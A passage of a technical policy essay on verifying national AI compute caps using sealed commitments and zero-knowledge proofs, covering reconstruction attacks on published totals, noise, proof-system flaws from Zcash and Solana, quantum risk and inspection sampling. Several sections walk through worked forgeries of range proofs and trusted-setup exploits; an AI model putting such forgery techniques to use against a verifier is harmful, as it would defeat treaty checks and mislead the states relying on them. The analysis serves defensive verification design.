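| 3 | 40 MW | 19,000 to 34,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 20 MW | 10,000 to 17,000 | 10,000 |

The rival no longer needs to know the rate, because it can work that out from the total. The result is exact only because the example assumes that every site uses the same chips and that the contracts match the power drawn. Each site's compute would be harder to estimate if a country used Chinese chips at one site and Nvidia chips at another. Still, a rival can use a single total to remove an error that shifts every estimate in the same direction, which analysts find hard to detect in any other way. Epoch AI tuned its cooling model against the few sites for which it had reference figures.

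### Several totals at once

An agreement might publish subtotals as well, broken down by region, owner or type of chip. Suppose the example country reports three of them:

- The eastern region, with sites 1 and 2, has 65,000.
- The state-owned company, with sites 1 and 3, has 60,000.
- The sites that use one particular chip, 2 and 3, have 45,000.

Adding the first two subtotals and subtracting the third gives twice the figure for site 1, so that site has 40,000. The figures for the other sites follow from this, with the national total needed for site 4. Even if each subtotal were wrong by up to 2,000, the estimate for site 1 would be wrong by at most 3,000.

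*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) showed how general the problem is. It considered a database that stores a secret 0 or 1 for each person and gives slightly wrong answers when asked how many 1s there are in a chosen group. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains two attacks on such databases step by step.

Suppose an attacker wants to know which of 100 sites hold a certain chip. The attacker asks how many sites in each possible group hold it, and each answer is wrong by at most 5. The attacker then picks any list of 0s and 1s, where 1 means that a site holds the chip, whose counts are all within 5 of the answers. Such a list can be wrong about at most 20 sites. If it had more than 20 errors, more than 10 would be of the same kind, say a 0 where the truth is 1. One of the questions covered exactly the sites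 with that kind of error, and for that group the list's count and the true count would differ by more than 10. But both counts are within 5 of the published answer, so they can differ by at most 10.

The first attack needs 2^100 questions, which is too many to ask. The second needs only a number of random questions proportional to the number of sites, and an ordinary optimisation method then finds the list. But it requires more accurate answers, with errors well below the square root of the number of sites, which is 10 for 100 sites. Both attacks also work when the secrets are whole numbers instead of bits, recovering most of them to within one unit.

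Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues report successful reconstruction attacks on Diffix, a commercial system designed to resist them. The US Census Bureau carried out a much larger reconstruction in 2018, which led it to change how it protected the 2020 census.

A quarterly national total is far from meeting these conditions. It always covers the same group, and a regime with 100 sites would collect only 40 totals in ten years, during which the sites would change. Subtotals would come much closer, because breaking the total down by a combined 30 regions, owners and chip types would give 30 different sums of the same 100 figures each quarter. Negotiators who want openness may be tempted to add such breakdowns, but each one makes the sealed site figures easier to recover.

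### Better analysis helps both sides

Outsiders' estimates will probably improve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a database whose 13 large American sites held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 per cent, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent.

In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that improvements in data analysis make an agreement both easier and harder to reach. The analysis that would uncover a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking compliance data. A series of aggregate reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages might reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. Rivals can also store the data and analyse it later with better systems.

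Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, thinks this creates a feedback loop. A state that fears unwanted inferences restricts what it hands over. The other side is then less certain about compliance, so opponents of the agreement in that country demand stricter checks, which increases the first state's fear. His remedy is "filterability", meaning that the parties can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and that the inspected state can check what the other side collected and kept. He calls it a conjecture that this would work against a state.

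His example is an agreement to declare training runs, which needs usage records from inside data centres. A capacity cap feeds less information into the loop, because the declarant can hand over sealed figures and a proof. Most outside estimates would also exist without any agreement, so negotiators should count only what the declarations add to them. But his main point still applies, because the satellite analysis that could expose an undeclared fifth site with 8,000 H100-equivalents also turns a published total into a figure for each declared site.

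### Publishing only a verdict

A proof that the sealed total is within the cap gives a rival a yes-or-no answer instead of a number. If the cap and the answer stay the same for ten years, the rival learns little from later rounds except that the country's total is still within the cap.

Verdicts leak more when the cap moves. A total between 0 and 127 takes seven answers to find, because each can rule out half of the remaining values. For a total of 95:

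| Cap | Within it? | Total lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | No | 64 and 127 |
| 95 | Yes | 64 and 95 |
| 79 | No | 80 and 95 |
| 87 | No | 88 and 95 |
| 91 | No | 92 and 95 |
| 93 | No | 94 and 95 |
| 94 | No | 95 and 95 |

No treaty would move its cap like this, since each "no" is a breach. A steady reduction in the cap is more likely. If the cap fell from 100 to 97 and the country passed, then asked for more time before a cut to 94, rivals would know that its total was 95, 96 or 97. Changing the chip weights has a similar effect, because the next check then tests a different total for the same chips.

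In a joint check, a declarant could learn another's total by changing its own entry and running the check again. In the earlier example of two countries under a joint cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, X had 40,000 and Y had 55,000. If X could rerun the check with entries of 45,000 and 46,000, it would get a pass and then a breach, and would know Y's figure to within 1,000. Allowing only one run per round, with each entry tied to a published commitment, prevents this. X could still overstate its holdings a little more each round until the result changed. It would then have to explain a breach caused by its own false entry, so the treaty should forbid overstating as well as understating.

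Outside information makes even a single verdict more revealing. In the power example, the rival knew that the country's chips supplied at least 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The four sites draw 190 megawatts, so the total had to be at least about 91,000. A verdict that the total is at most 100,000 then narrows the rival's estimate for site 1 from 38,000–67,000 to 38,000–42,000. The rival learns almost as much as it would from the exact total. No protocol could prevent this, because the upper limit is the fact the rival wanted to verify. A country whose total is far below the limit gives away much less.

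### Coarser figures

Countries that want to publish a total can make it less precise, but each way of doing so weakens verification.

The country could publish its total rounded up to the next 10,000, and use range proofs to show that it had rounded correctly. Totals of 75,000 and 95,000 would become 80,000 and 100,000, so the new site could have anything from 11,000 to 29,000. A breach would still show, because 101,000 rounds up to 110,000. Rounding to the nearest 10,000 would hide some breaches, since 104,000 would become 100,000. The verifier would lose early warning, because a country that grew from 91,000 to 100,000 would appear not to have changed. The verifier would also still learn when the total crosses a rounding boundary. If the published figure moves from 80,000 to 90,000, the country has just passed 80,000.

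Declaring the total once a year instead of four times makes each change harder to attribute, because more sites open between declarations. But a breach could then last almost a year before a declaration was due. Epoch AI projects that Horinger alone will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an increase equal to more than half of the example country's cap.

The country could start up two sites in the same round and declare them as one entry. Subtracting the previous round's total from the new one then gives only the sum of the two sites, so the verifier cannot check a limit on each site. Inspectors who test the entry must also count both sites at the same time, because otherwise the country could move chips from one to the other between visits.

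Padding the declaration with empty rows, which hides the number of sites, doesn't help against satellites that can count buildings.

### Adding noise

The Census Bureau responded to reconstruction with differential privacy, a way of adding random errors that puts a provable limit on what anyone can learn. For a compute total, the parties would first choose the size of the change they want to hide, say 10,000 H100-equivalents. A publishing method is differentially private with parameter ε if, for any two totals that differ by at most that much, no published result is more than e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

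With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. A rival who thought a site was equally likely to have grown by 10,000 or not could be at most 73 per cent sure after seeing the result. This holds whatever else the rival knows about the other sites. Rounding can't guarantee that.

The usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is highest at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The notes for *CS 599*, a Boston University course on security and privacy, give its formula, which for noise z centred on zero is

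density of z = (1 / 2b) × exp(−|z| / b)

The scale b sets how widely the noise spreads. Changing the true total by 10 changes |z| / b by at most 10 / b, so a scale of 10 keeps the ratio of the two densities to at most e^1, as the definition requires.

The chance that the noise is larger than a positive number t is ½ × exp(−t / b). A compliant country with a total of 95 would appear to exceed the cap of 100 whenever the noise is above 5, which would happen in about 30 per cent of rounds (½ × exp(−0.5)). A country with a total of 105 would appear to comply equally often. To reduce false alarms to 1 per cent, a country would have to keep its total at 61 or below, leaving 39 per cent of its allowance unused.

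Better-designed noise would not solve this, because differential privacy by definition makes nearby totals hard to tell apart. A census can tolerate the resulting small errors in a town's population, but enforcing a hard limit requires people to distinguish totals on either side of it. The totals 95 and 105 differ by 10, so with ε = 1 any alarm can be at most 2.7 times as likely at 105 as at 95. If the parties accept false alarms in 1 per cent of rounds at 95, they can detect a breach at 105 in at most 2.7 per cent. To detect it in 99 per cent, they would need an ε of about 4.6, at which a rival who began undecided could become 99 per cent sure of what the noise was supposed to hide.

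Each new noisy total a country publishes reveals more, because the values of ε add up. Four quarterly totals with ε = 1 have a combined ε of 4, and the undecided rival could become 98 per cent sure about something that affected all four, such as an extra 10,000 chips present throughout the year. To keep the whole year within ε = 1, each quarterly total can use only ε = 0.25. The noise then needs a scale of 40, and the country with 95 appears to be in breach 44 per cent of the time.

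The rival can simply average the noisy figures. Noise of scale 10 has a standard deviation of about 14, but if the total stays the same for 16 rounds, the average has a standard deviation of only 3.5. The country could reuse the same noisy figure until its total changed, but then a new figure would reveal the change.

Neither the country nor the verifier can be trusted to draw the noise alone. The country could choose a negative number to lower its reported total, and a verifier that knew the noise could subtract it. One solution is for the country to commit to a random number before the verifier publishes another. The country then derives the noise from both numbers and proves, with a SNARK, that it added this noise to the sealed total. Neither side can control the noise, and the verifier doesn't learn it.

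Noise is more useful for figures that nobody compares with a limit. If governments wanted to publish compute by region or chip type, they could add noise to those breakdowns, as the Massachusetts team did with its workforce totals, and prove compliance separately on the exact sealed figures. Each published breakdown would still use up some of the privacy allowance.

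## How could the proof system itself fail?

Every check described so far works only if a country can't make a passing proof of a false statement. Cryptographers prove this mathematically, under assumptions about the public parameters, the program and the difficulty of certain problems. Digital currencies have relied on such proofs since 2016, and their developers have several times found one of these assumptions to be wrong.

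### The secret in a trusted setup

Some proof systems, including KZG and Groth16, need public parameters generated from secret random numbers. KZG uses one such number, s. The generator publishes g^s, g^(s²), g^(s³) and so on, and anyone can combine these values into a commitment to a polynomial without knowing s. Nobody needs s afterwards, so the generator should destroy it.

Suppose the generator keeps s, which is 35. A country seals the polynomial 40 + 3X, which at X = 0 equals its first site's figure, 40. The commitment contains 40 + 3 × 35 = 145. To prove that the figure is 40, the country subtracts 40 from the polynomial and shows that the remainder, 3X, is a multiple of X. It sends the quotient, 3, and the verifier checks that 145 − 40 = 3 × 35. All these numbers are hidden in exponents, so the verifier uses a special kind of group that lets it check one multiplication of hidden numbers.

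A country that knows s can falsely claim that the figure is 5. It needs a number q for which 145 − 5 = q × 35, and q = 4 works. An honest calculation couldn't produce this q, because 40 + 3X − 5 isn't a multiple of X, but the verifier checks only the equation. In the same way, the country could seal a figure of 140,000 H100-equivalents and produce an accepted proof that it had 95,000. It could do this in every declaration round until somebody replaced the parameters.

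### Ceremonies

Several parties can generate the parameters together so that none of them learns s. In the toy group, the first party picks 5 and publishes 4^5 and 4^25, whose remainders are 1024 and 1909. The second picks 7, raises the first value to the power 7 and the second to the power 49, and publishes 426 and 1697. These are 4^35 and 4^(35²), so s is now 35, but each party knows only its own factor. Each party also proves that it built on the previous values. Otherwise the last one could discard them and start again from its own number.

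Finding s requires every factor, so one contributor who destroys its factor protects everyone. If rivals such as the United States and China both contribute, each can be sure, without trusting the other, that nobody knows s, provided that it destroyed its own factor and no spy copied it first. Third states have less assurance, because if the two shared a cap, they might both keep their factors and pool them. Every state that relies on the proofs should therefore contribute.

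Two governments that check only each other could skip the ceremony and each generate the parameters for the other's proofs. Only the country making a proof gains by forging it, so it does no harm if the verifier knows s. Before using the parameters, the country making the proof would have to check that they were well formed, since malformed ones could expose its figures.

Zcash, a currency that hides payment amounts, launched in 2016 with parameters generated by six contributors in different places. They worked on computers without network connections, passed data on DVDs and afterwards destroyed the secrets on the machines. For its 2018 Sapling upgrade, Zcash held a larger ceremony to generate parameters, with two phases and about 90 contributors in each. The first phase produces parameters that many circuits can share, and the second adapts them to one circuit. Ethereum's KZG ceremony in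 2023 collected more than 141,000 contributions.

In February 2026 two smaller projects lost money because they had skipped the second phase. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains how. Groth16's verifier checks an equation between hidden numbers:

A × B = α × β + X × γ + C × δ

The setup fixes α, β, γ and δ, the verifier computes X from the public part of the claim, and A, B and C make up the proof. The standard software gives γ and δ the same placeholder value and relies on the second phase of the setup to change δ. If nobody contributes to that phase, a forger can copy α and β from the public parameters as A and B, and set C to −X. The last two terms in the verifier's check then cancel, and the proof passes whatever the claim is.

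An attacker used this mistake to empty Veil, a pool for private payments, in 29 withdrawals totaling 2.9 ETH. Friendly hackers removed about $1.4 million from Foom, a lottery, before an attacker could. zkSecurity calls these the first known exploits against live zero-knowledge circuits. Anyone could have found the mistake by comparing two published values, so a treaty body should make that comparison itself.

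### Doing without the secret

Proof systems without a setup secret are called transparent. Bulletproofs need only public elements that nobody knows how to relate to each other. Solana, a blockchain that uses Bulletproofs, derives the second element of its commitments by hashing the first, according to zkSecurity's *Solana Confidential Transfers* (2025). Other transparent systems use only hash functions. In these systems, the country encodes its calculation so that any error spreads over the whole record, commits to the record with a Merkle tree, and reveals the parts that the verifier picks at random.

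The sizes and times in the first three rows below come from the tests by Christ and colleagues cited earlier. The other rows give only orders of magnitude.

| System | Secret to destroy? | Proof for one 64-digit number | Checking time | Main assumption | Sound against a quantum computer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Yes | 192 bytes | Milliseconds | Hardness of problems in pairing groups | No |
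| KZG range proof | Yes | 576 bytes | 5.7 milliseconds | Hardness of problems in pairing groups | No |
| Bulletproofs | No | 672 bytes | 2.5 milliseconds | Discrete logarithms are hard | No |
| Hash-based proofs | No | Tens of kilobytes or more | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds | A good hash function | Probably |

Developers often shorten hash-based proofs, which look like the most conservative option, by relying on a conjecture about error-correcting codes. In late 2025 researchers disproved the strongest form of that conjecture. Parameters with a full proof need about twice as many random openings, but the extra length hardly matters for a quarterly declaration.

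### A mistake in the recipe

Parameters can be unsound even if every contributor to the ceremony is honest. On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found a mistake in the 2014 paper that described Zcash's proof system (Hackett, 2019, *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*).

The paper's setup procedure computed some group elements that honest users don't need. A cheating prover could use them to bypass a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into a proof of another that would pass verification. Zcash's parameter files left these elements out, but the published record of the 2016 ceremony that generated those files contained them. According to the Electric Coin Company (2019), anyone with that record could have made false proofs.

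The paper had no dedicated security proof and relied on the proof for a similar scheme. A Microsoft researcher found a different mistake in the paper in 2015 but missed this one. The company's own cryptographers also missed the flaw when they tried to write the missing proof.

Four people knew about the flaw for the next eight months. They took the ceremony record offline, told the public that someone had deleted it by accident, and replaced the proof system as part of the Sapling upgrade that October. The company disclosed everything in February 2019, after rebuilding the record from the contributors' DVDs. It had kept the flaw secret to protect users. A government whose cryptographers found such a flaw in a treaty's proof system could keep it secret just as easily, and might have a reason to exploit it.

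### What the hash leaves out

In April 2022 the US security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a class of flaws it named Frozen Heart, in which programs left required inputs out of the hash that replaces the verifier's challenges. It found them in implementations of three proof systems, including Bulletproofs, where the mistake came from the original paper by Bünz and colleagues. The paper left the commitments out of the hash, and Bünz and colleagues have since corrected the error.

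Suppose a country has sites of 60, 40, 30 and 10, a total of 140 against a cap of 100. Bulletproofs check all entries at once by mixing them with powers of a random number z. If z is 2, the weights for five sites and the headroom are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The country can then cheat as follows:

1. It makes an honest proof for five empty sites and a headroom of 100. The mixed sum is 32 × 100 = 3200, which wraps to 143 on the circle of 1019.
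2. Because the hash doesn't cover the commitments, the country can now replace them without changing z. It needs other entries with the same mixed sum.
3. Its true sites contribute 60 + 80 + 120 + 80 = 340. It adds a fake fifth entry of −4, which makes the headroom −36.
4. The mixed sum is 340 − 64 − 1152 = −876, which also wraps to 143, and the proof passes.

If the hash covered the commitments, replacing them would have changed z and spoiled the match.

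In 2025, Solana's developers fixed two flaws of this kind in the program that checks proofs for hidden payments. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) reports that a researcher called LonelySloth sent in a working forgery on 16 April. Security firms had already audited the program, but it left several values out of the hash, so an attacker could have minted unlimited tokens. The engineers patched the flaw, found and patched a similar one elsewhere in the program, and had most of the network running the fixes within three days.

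On 10 June, a second researcher reported a new forgery, which affected an either/or proof like the one that shows a digit is 0 or 1. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* traces the flaw to the part of the challenge that the prover chooses. The program merged several checks into one by weighting them with a random number w, but it computed w without first hashing the prover's part. A cheating prover could therefore see w before choosing its part, and choose it so that the errors in the checks cancelled. If w is 3, an error of −6 in the first check cancels an error of 2 in the second, since −6 + 3 × 2 = 0.

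The repair took one line of code. Solana had by then switched the program off, and the Solana Foundation's second *Post Mortem* (2025) adds that almost nobody was using it for real payments. Neither flaw has a known exploit. The auditors who reviewed the code that autumn found nothing serious, but they questioned whether merging the checks was worthwhile, since it had caused two bugs for debatable gains in speed. A body that checks one declaration a quarter does not need the extra speed, so it can keep the checks separate.

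A compute cap may not need the hash either. A currency has thousands of verifiers who can't all talk to the payer, while a cap might have two or ten. A country with ten sites could prove its total in a live exchange, answering about a dozen random challenges. Several verifying states could each supply part of every challenge, sealing their parts before anyone reveals them. A live exchange removes the Frozen Heart class of bugs, but a recording of it doesn't convince a state that took no part, because the participants could have agreed on the challenges beforehand.

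A theoretical result adds to the case for live challenges. In early 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements in a widely studied proof system even if the program hashes everything it should. Earlier attacks of this kind had worked only on protocols that cryptographers designed to fail. The new attack uses a circuit that computes the hash function itself, so it can predict its own challenges. For any circuit, they could write another that gives the same results on every input, and then prove a false output for it.

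The attack works only if a cheater can influence the circuit. A check that uses only a few range proofs contains no hash function to exploit, and the sum rule is short enough for both sides to write together. A register of sites is more exposed if its circuit reads hashed records. The parties should at least keep the hash that generates the challenges out of the circuit, and no declarant should write the circuit alone.

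### Missing constraints

Circuits fail most often because someone leaves out an equation. If b × (b − 1) = 0 is missing for one digit, the country can enter 974 as that digit, and the wraparound cheat works again. For a 2024 survey, Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 documented flaws in SNARK software, mostly from audit reports. Most were in the circuits, and about 96 per cent of the circuit flaws were missing constraints.

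These mistakes can be tiny. In 2019, a line in a popular circuit library used by the payment mixer Tornado Cash assigned a value without constraining it, because its operator was missing two characters. Testing rarely exposes such an error, because an honest user's program still computes the right value. The system fails only when someone runs a dishonest program.

The most serious case so far came to light on 29 May 2026. Zcash had moved most of its hidden coins to a pool called Orchard, whose proof system needs no setup ceremony that could go wrong. Taylor Hornby, a security researcher, found that Orchard's circuit let a prover feed false inputs into one multiplication and still pass the check. His test program created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private copy of the network. The flaw had existed since the pool opened in May 2022, and BlockSec notes that several audits had missed it.

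Shielded Labs, a non-profit that works on Zcash, had hired Hornby in April to look for this kind of flaw. He found it with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, one day after the model's release. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026), the developers froze the pool before repairing the circuit, because publishing the repair first would have shown attackers where to look. They finished within a week. Faster searching also helps attackers if they look first, and an intelligence service that found the flaw would not have reported it.

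### Why a forged total leaves no trace

Nobody can tell from the Orchard records whether someone used the flaw, because the proofs hide every amount and counterfeit coins look like real ones. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) argues that exploitation was unlikely, mainly because so few people could have found the flaw, but advises users not to rely on that judgement. The argument is weaker for a treaty, since some of the few people able to find such a flaw work for governments.

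Zcash limits the damage with an accounting rule outside the proof. The network tracks how many coins publicly entered each pool and lets no more than that leave. In July 2026 it closed Orchard to everything but withdrawals and opened a replacement called Ironwood. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* reports that, according to founder Zooko Wilcox, the rule guarantees that the supply in use is now correct, but not that nobody ever made counterfeits. Galaxy Research, part of a firm that may hold the currency, points out that if somebody did, the loss falls on the owners who withdraw last. Two days after the change, about 3.3 million coins were still in Orchard.

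A country's chips have no public boundary like that, apart from sales records and physical counts. A forged proof that a total of 140 is under a limit of 100 would look like all the others in the archive and, unlike a counterfeit coin, would have no recipient who might complain.

Old proofs would be easier to recheck under a compute cap than in Zcash, because a treaty can require countries to prove their totals again, while nobody can make all the anonymous owners of Orchard's coins re-prove their balances. The verifier keeps each round's commitments, and the country keeps the figures and blinding values. If someone finds a flaw in the range proof, the country has to prove its old rounds again with a repaired system. It can't do so if its real total was over the cap, because the commitments still bind it to the original figures. The treaty would need to require countries to keep their blinding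 values and treat losing them as a serious matter, since a cheating country could otherwise avoid the check by losing them. Re-proving doesn't help while a flaw remains secret, or if the flaw is in the commitments.

### What the safeguards have achieved

Independent programs catch individual programmers' slips but do little against a mistake in the design they share. Several projects separately implemented the flawed 2014 paper, and the error appeared in some of their programs but not others. Zcash's original software library happened to be safe with its own parameter generator, because that generator never published the extra elements. The Frozen Heart flaw in Bulletproofs likewise spread from published instructions. Two governments would do better to write their programs from a specification that both have checked than from the same paper.

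Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program or circuit does what its specification requires, and having a computer check every step. It used to take years, but Zcash's developers say AI tools have cut the work to weeks, according to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026). For zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026), two consultants took a week to produce a computer-checked proof that the whole repaired Orchard circuit accepts only what the specification allows.

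The auditors acknowledge two limits to their verification. They translated the circuit by hand, with AI help, and no automated check confirms that the translation matches the code that runs, so they might have verified a slightly different circuit. People also hadn't reviewed every part of the specification. One sub-circuit, a hash function, was unsound for empty inputs, but the AI-written translation silently required a non-empty input, so the proof succeeded and hid the problem. This did no harm because Orchard never hashes an empty input. In July, zkSecurity was working to remove both limits.

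Other teams are working on the remaining gaps. Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) presents a tool that automatically extracts the constraints from circuits written in the framework that Orchard uses. Lean's *ArkLib* describes a library for checking the security proofs of proof systems. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) reports that the Zcash co-founder Sean Bowe said the effort had eliminated all sources of undetectable counterfeiting from the new Ironwood pool. This was a strong claim, since the pool had opened only hours earlier. A compute cap should be easier to verify, because its specification fits on a page. Every entry must be at least zero, and the weighted sum must be at most the cap.

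A country could also prove its total twice, using two unrelated proof systems, much as the warhead prototype pairs two national hash functions. As with the hashes, cheating would require a flaw in both systems, but a leak in either would expose the figures. Both proofs would also refer to the same Pedersen commitments, so breaking the commitments would defeat both proofs.

Spot openings don't rely on the proof system. The verifier picks a sealed entry and the country opens it, which would immediately expose a fake entry of −4. But a country that can forge the headroom proof can seal four true figures that total 140, and opening any one of them reveals nothing wrong. The verifier therefore needs to see the total. To limit what this reveals, the treaty could have the verifier draw a random round at least two years old and ask for that round's total and the sum of its blinding values. If a country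 forged its proofs in a fifth of all rounds, four such draws would have about a 59 per cent chance of exposing it (1 − 0.8^4). The country would disclose a few outdated totals, and the draws would work even against flaws that nobody else has found.

### A large quantum computer

A large enough quantum computer could find the logarithm of h to base g, the number that let the country in the toy group open a commitment to 40 as 60. Pedersen commitments would then no longer be binding, and proofs built on them, including Bulletproofs, could be forged. Neither the commitments nor the proofs would reveal past figures, because the commitments hide them even from someone who knows the logarithm.

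Estimates of how large a quantum computer would be needed have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, a related problem, would take 20 million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In May 2025 Gidney cut this to under a million, running for less than a week. For the 256-bit elliptic curves that commitments normally use, researchers at Google estimated in March 2026 that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break them in minutes. The chip Google used to demonstrate improving error correction in late 2024 had 105. Nobody knows when a large enough quantum computer will exist, but a draft plan from NIST, the US standards agency, would end government use of elliptic-curve signatures after 2035, and a compute agreement might well last that long.

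For a treaty, the danger is that a government secretly builds a quantum computer that can break its commitments, then reopens them to match whatever an inspector finds. A simple precaution is to require each blinding value to be the hash of the figure and a long secret number, which the country reveals when it opens the commitment. A quantum computer could still find a blinding value to match a false figure, but the country would also need a secret number that produces exactly that value when hashed with the false figure. Nobody knows a practical way to find one, even with a quantum computer. The drawback is that keeping the figure hidden then depends on the hash function as well. The precaution also protects only openings of single sites, not of totals, because a sum of hashes is not itself a hash. Zcash has taken a step in a similar direction with Ironwood, whose coins follow a format meant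 to let owners recover them if quantum computers break the current cryptography.

Some range proofs would remain sound against quantum computers, but they have been used much less than Bulletproofs. Some rest on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, in which finding short distances appears to be hard even for quantum computers. Lattice commitments can be added like Pedersen commitments, though only a limited number of times, and a range proof takes several kilobytes, roughly ten times as much as a Bulletproof. Hash-based proofs are longer still, and their commitments can't be added, so the country has to prove the sum inside the circuit. NIST has published standards for quantum-resistant signatures and key exchange since 2024, but none for range proofs. Either kind of proof would be practical for a quarterly declaration today. But lattice and hash-based programs are newer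 and more complicated than Bulletproofs, so for some years the more immediate risk in switching would be another missing constraint.

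## What does a valid proof leave unproved?

Even a proof system with none of these flaws covers only the figures that a country chose to seal. The example country's proof would still pass if the country understated one of its four sites by 8,000 H100-equivalents or left out a fifth site of that size. Inspectors can catch the understatement by visiting the listed sites, but they need other evidence to find an omitted site.

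### Drawing sites by lot

Suppose a country declares 200 sites and has understated 10 of them. Inspectors draw 20 sites at random, count the chips there and have the country open the matching commitments. The first false site escapes with a probability of 180/200, because the inspectors leave out 180 of the 200 sites. If it escapes, the second does so with a probability of 179/199, and so on for all ten:

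chance of missing all ten = 180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191 ≈ 0.34

The inspectors therefore find at least one false site with a probability of about 66 per cent. For N declared sites, k false ones and n inspections, the formula is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

A country that wanted to hide 8,000 H100-equivalents would do better to put them all in one site than to spread them over ten, because 20 inspections would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding a single false site.

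| False sites among 200 | Sites inspected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 66% |
| 10 | 51 | 95% |
| 1 | 20 | 10% |
| 1 | 190 | 95% |

If the one false site stays false and the inspectors make a new random draw each quarter, their chance of having found it rises to 34 per cent after a year and 72 per cent after three. They could also use satellite pictures to judge which buildings are largest, visit those every year, and choose randomly only among the rest.

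Whether a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating depends on the penalty. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that a cheat who wants to stay hidden gives up when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. At 10 per cent per round, the penalty must be more than ten times what the country gains in that round.

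The country must also be unable to predict the draw. It must publish its commitments before the draw, and neither side should control the random choice. Inspectors then have to arrive before the country can truck the surplus chips away. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install security cameras after the first count, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay where they are.

Each inspection reveals one site's figure to the inspectors, so the country loses some secrecy. If they inspected 20 of the 200 sites at random each quarter, they would have seen 57 per cent of the sites at least once after two years (1 − 0.9^8).

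### Sites that nobody declared

Inspectors who draw sites at random from the declared list can never pick an undeclared one. They could visit all 200 declared sites, find every count correct and still not know whether a 201st exists.

The most promising evidence comes from chip production and sales. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips and developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites. They would locate the chips once, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keep them under observation. Future chips might report their rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the response times limit how far away a chip can be. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers.

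The verifier can also check the sealed figures against sales records. If chipmakers report delivering 103,000 H100-equivalents to the example country, the verifier can demand a second range proof showing that the declared total is at least 103,000 minus whatever inspectors have certified as destroyed. A country that declared 95,000 and destroyed nothing would be 8,000 short and couldn't produce the proof. No published design appears to include this check, but it needs only the commitments and range proofs already described.

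The check is only as reliable as the records, which miss smuggled chips, may miss chips that a country makes for itself, and are weak on chips sold before counting began. Epoch AI estimates that there are more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and a 1 per cent error in that figure would be at least 150,000, more than the example country's whole cap.

Power and satellite data can reveal a hidden building if it is large enough. Two known sites have 480 to 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At those rates, 8,000 H100-equivalents would draw roughly 10 to 17 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might also use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could locate a site with 10,000, which is slightly larger. Splitting the chips among eight buildings would make them harder to find. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to their six main layers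 of verification, and as less robust than those layers.

People may be a better source, because someone has to install, cool and repair 8,000 chips, and any of them might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, since the result depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Their doubt seems justified for a state that can punish its own engineers, but less so for a firm under a national cap, where the law can protect an employee who reports it.

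Baker and colleagues also note that a cheater will choose whichever route is least likely to be detected. Raising the chance of catching a false entry from 66 to 95 per cent therefore achieves little if a hidden site has only a 30 per cent chance of being found. They add that this rule of thumb does not account for small violations spread over several routes, such as understating one site by 4,000 and hiding another 4,000 elsewhere.

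### Caps on use

A cap on operations is harder to check than a cap on installed chips, because a finished calculation leaves nothing to count.

Suppose the example country, with 95,000 H100-equivalents, accepts a cap of 4 × 10^26 operations per quarter and declares 3.5 × 10^26. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers for 90 days, its chips could have performed 7.3 × 10^26. The verifier needs evidence that the country used no more than 0.5 × 10^26 of the remaining 3.8 × 10^26 for undeclared work. Range proofs can show that the declared operations add up to less than the cap, but they can't show that the chips were idle the rest of the time.

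The simplest evidence is a switched-off chip. If inspectors disconnected the power to 43,000 of the chips and sealed them, the other 52,000 could not exceed the cap in 16-bit arithmetic, whatever they ran. But this would cap installed capacity instead of use, so the country could no longer choose to run all its chips half the time.

Compute accounting is meant to preserve that freedom. Applied to sealed records, the approach that Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues describe would work roughly like this:

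1. The country logs every job, with the chips and hours it used, and seals the entries.
2. The verifier picks entries at random and has parts of those jobs run again, to see whether they give the recorded results.
3. The two sides add up the chip-hours of the declared jobs and subtract them from the hours that the installed chips could have supplied.
4. The verifier checks that the remainder is too small for a violation.

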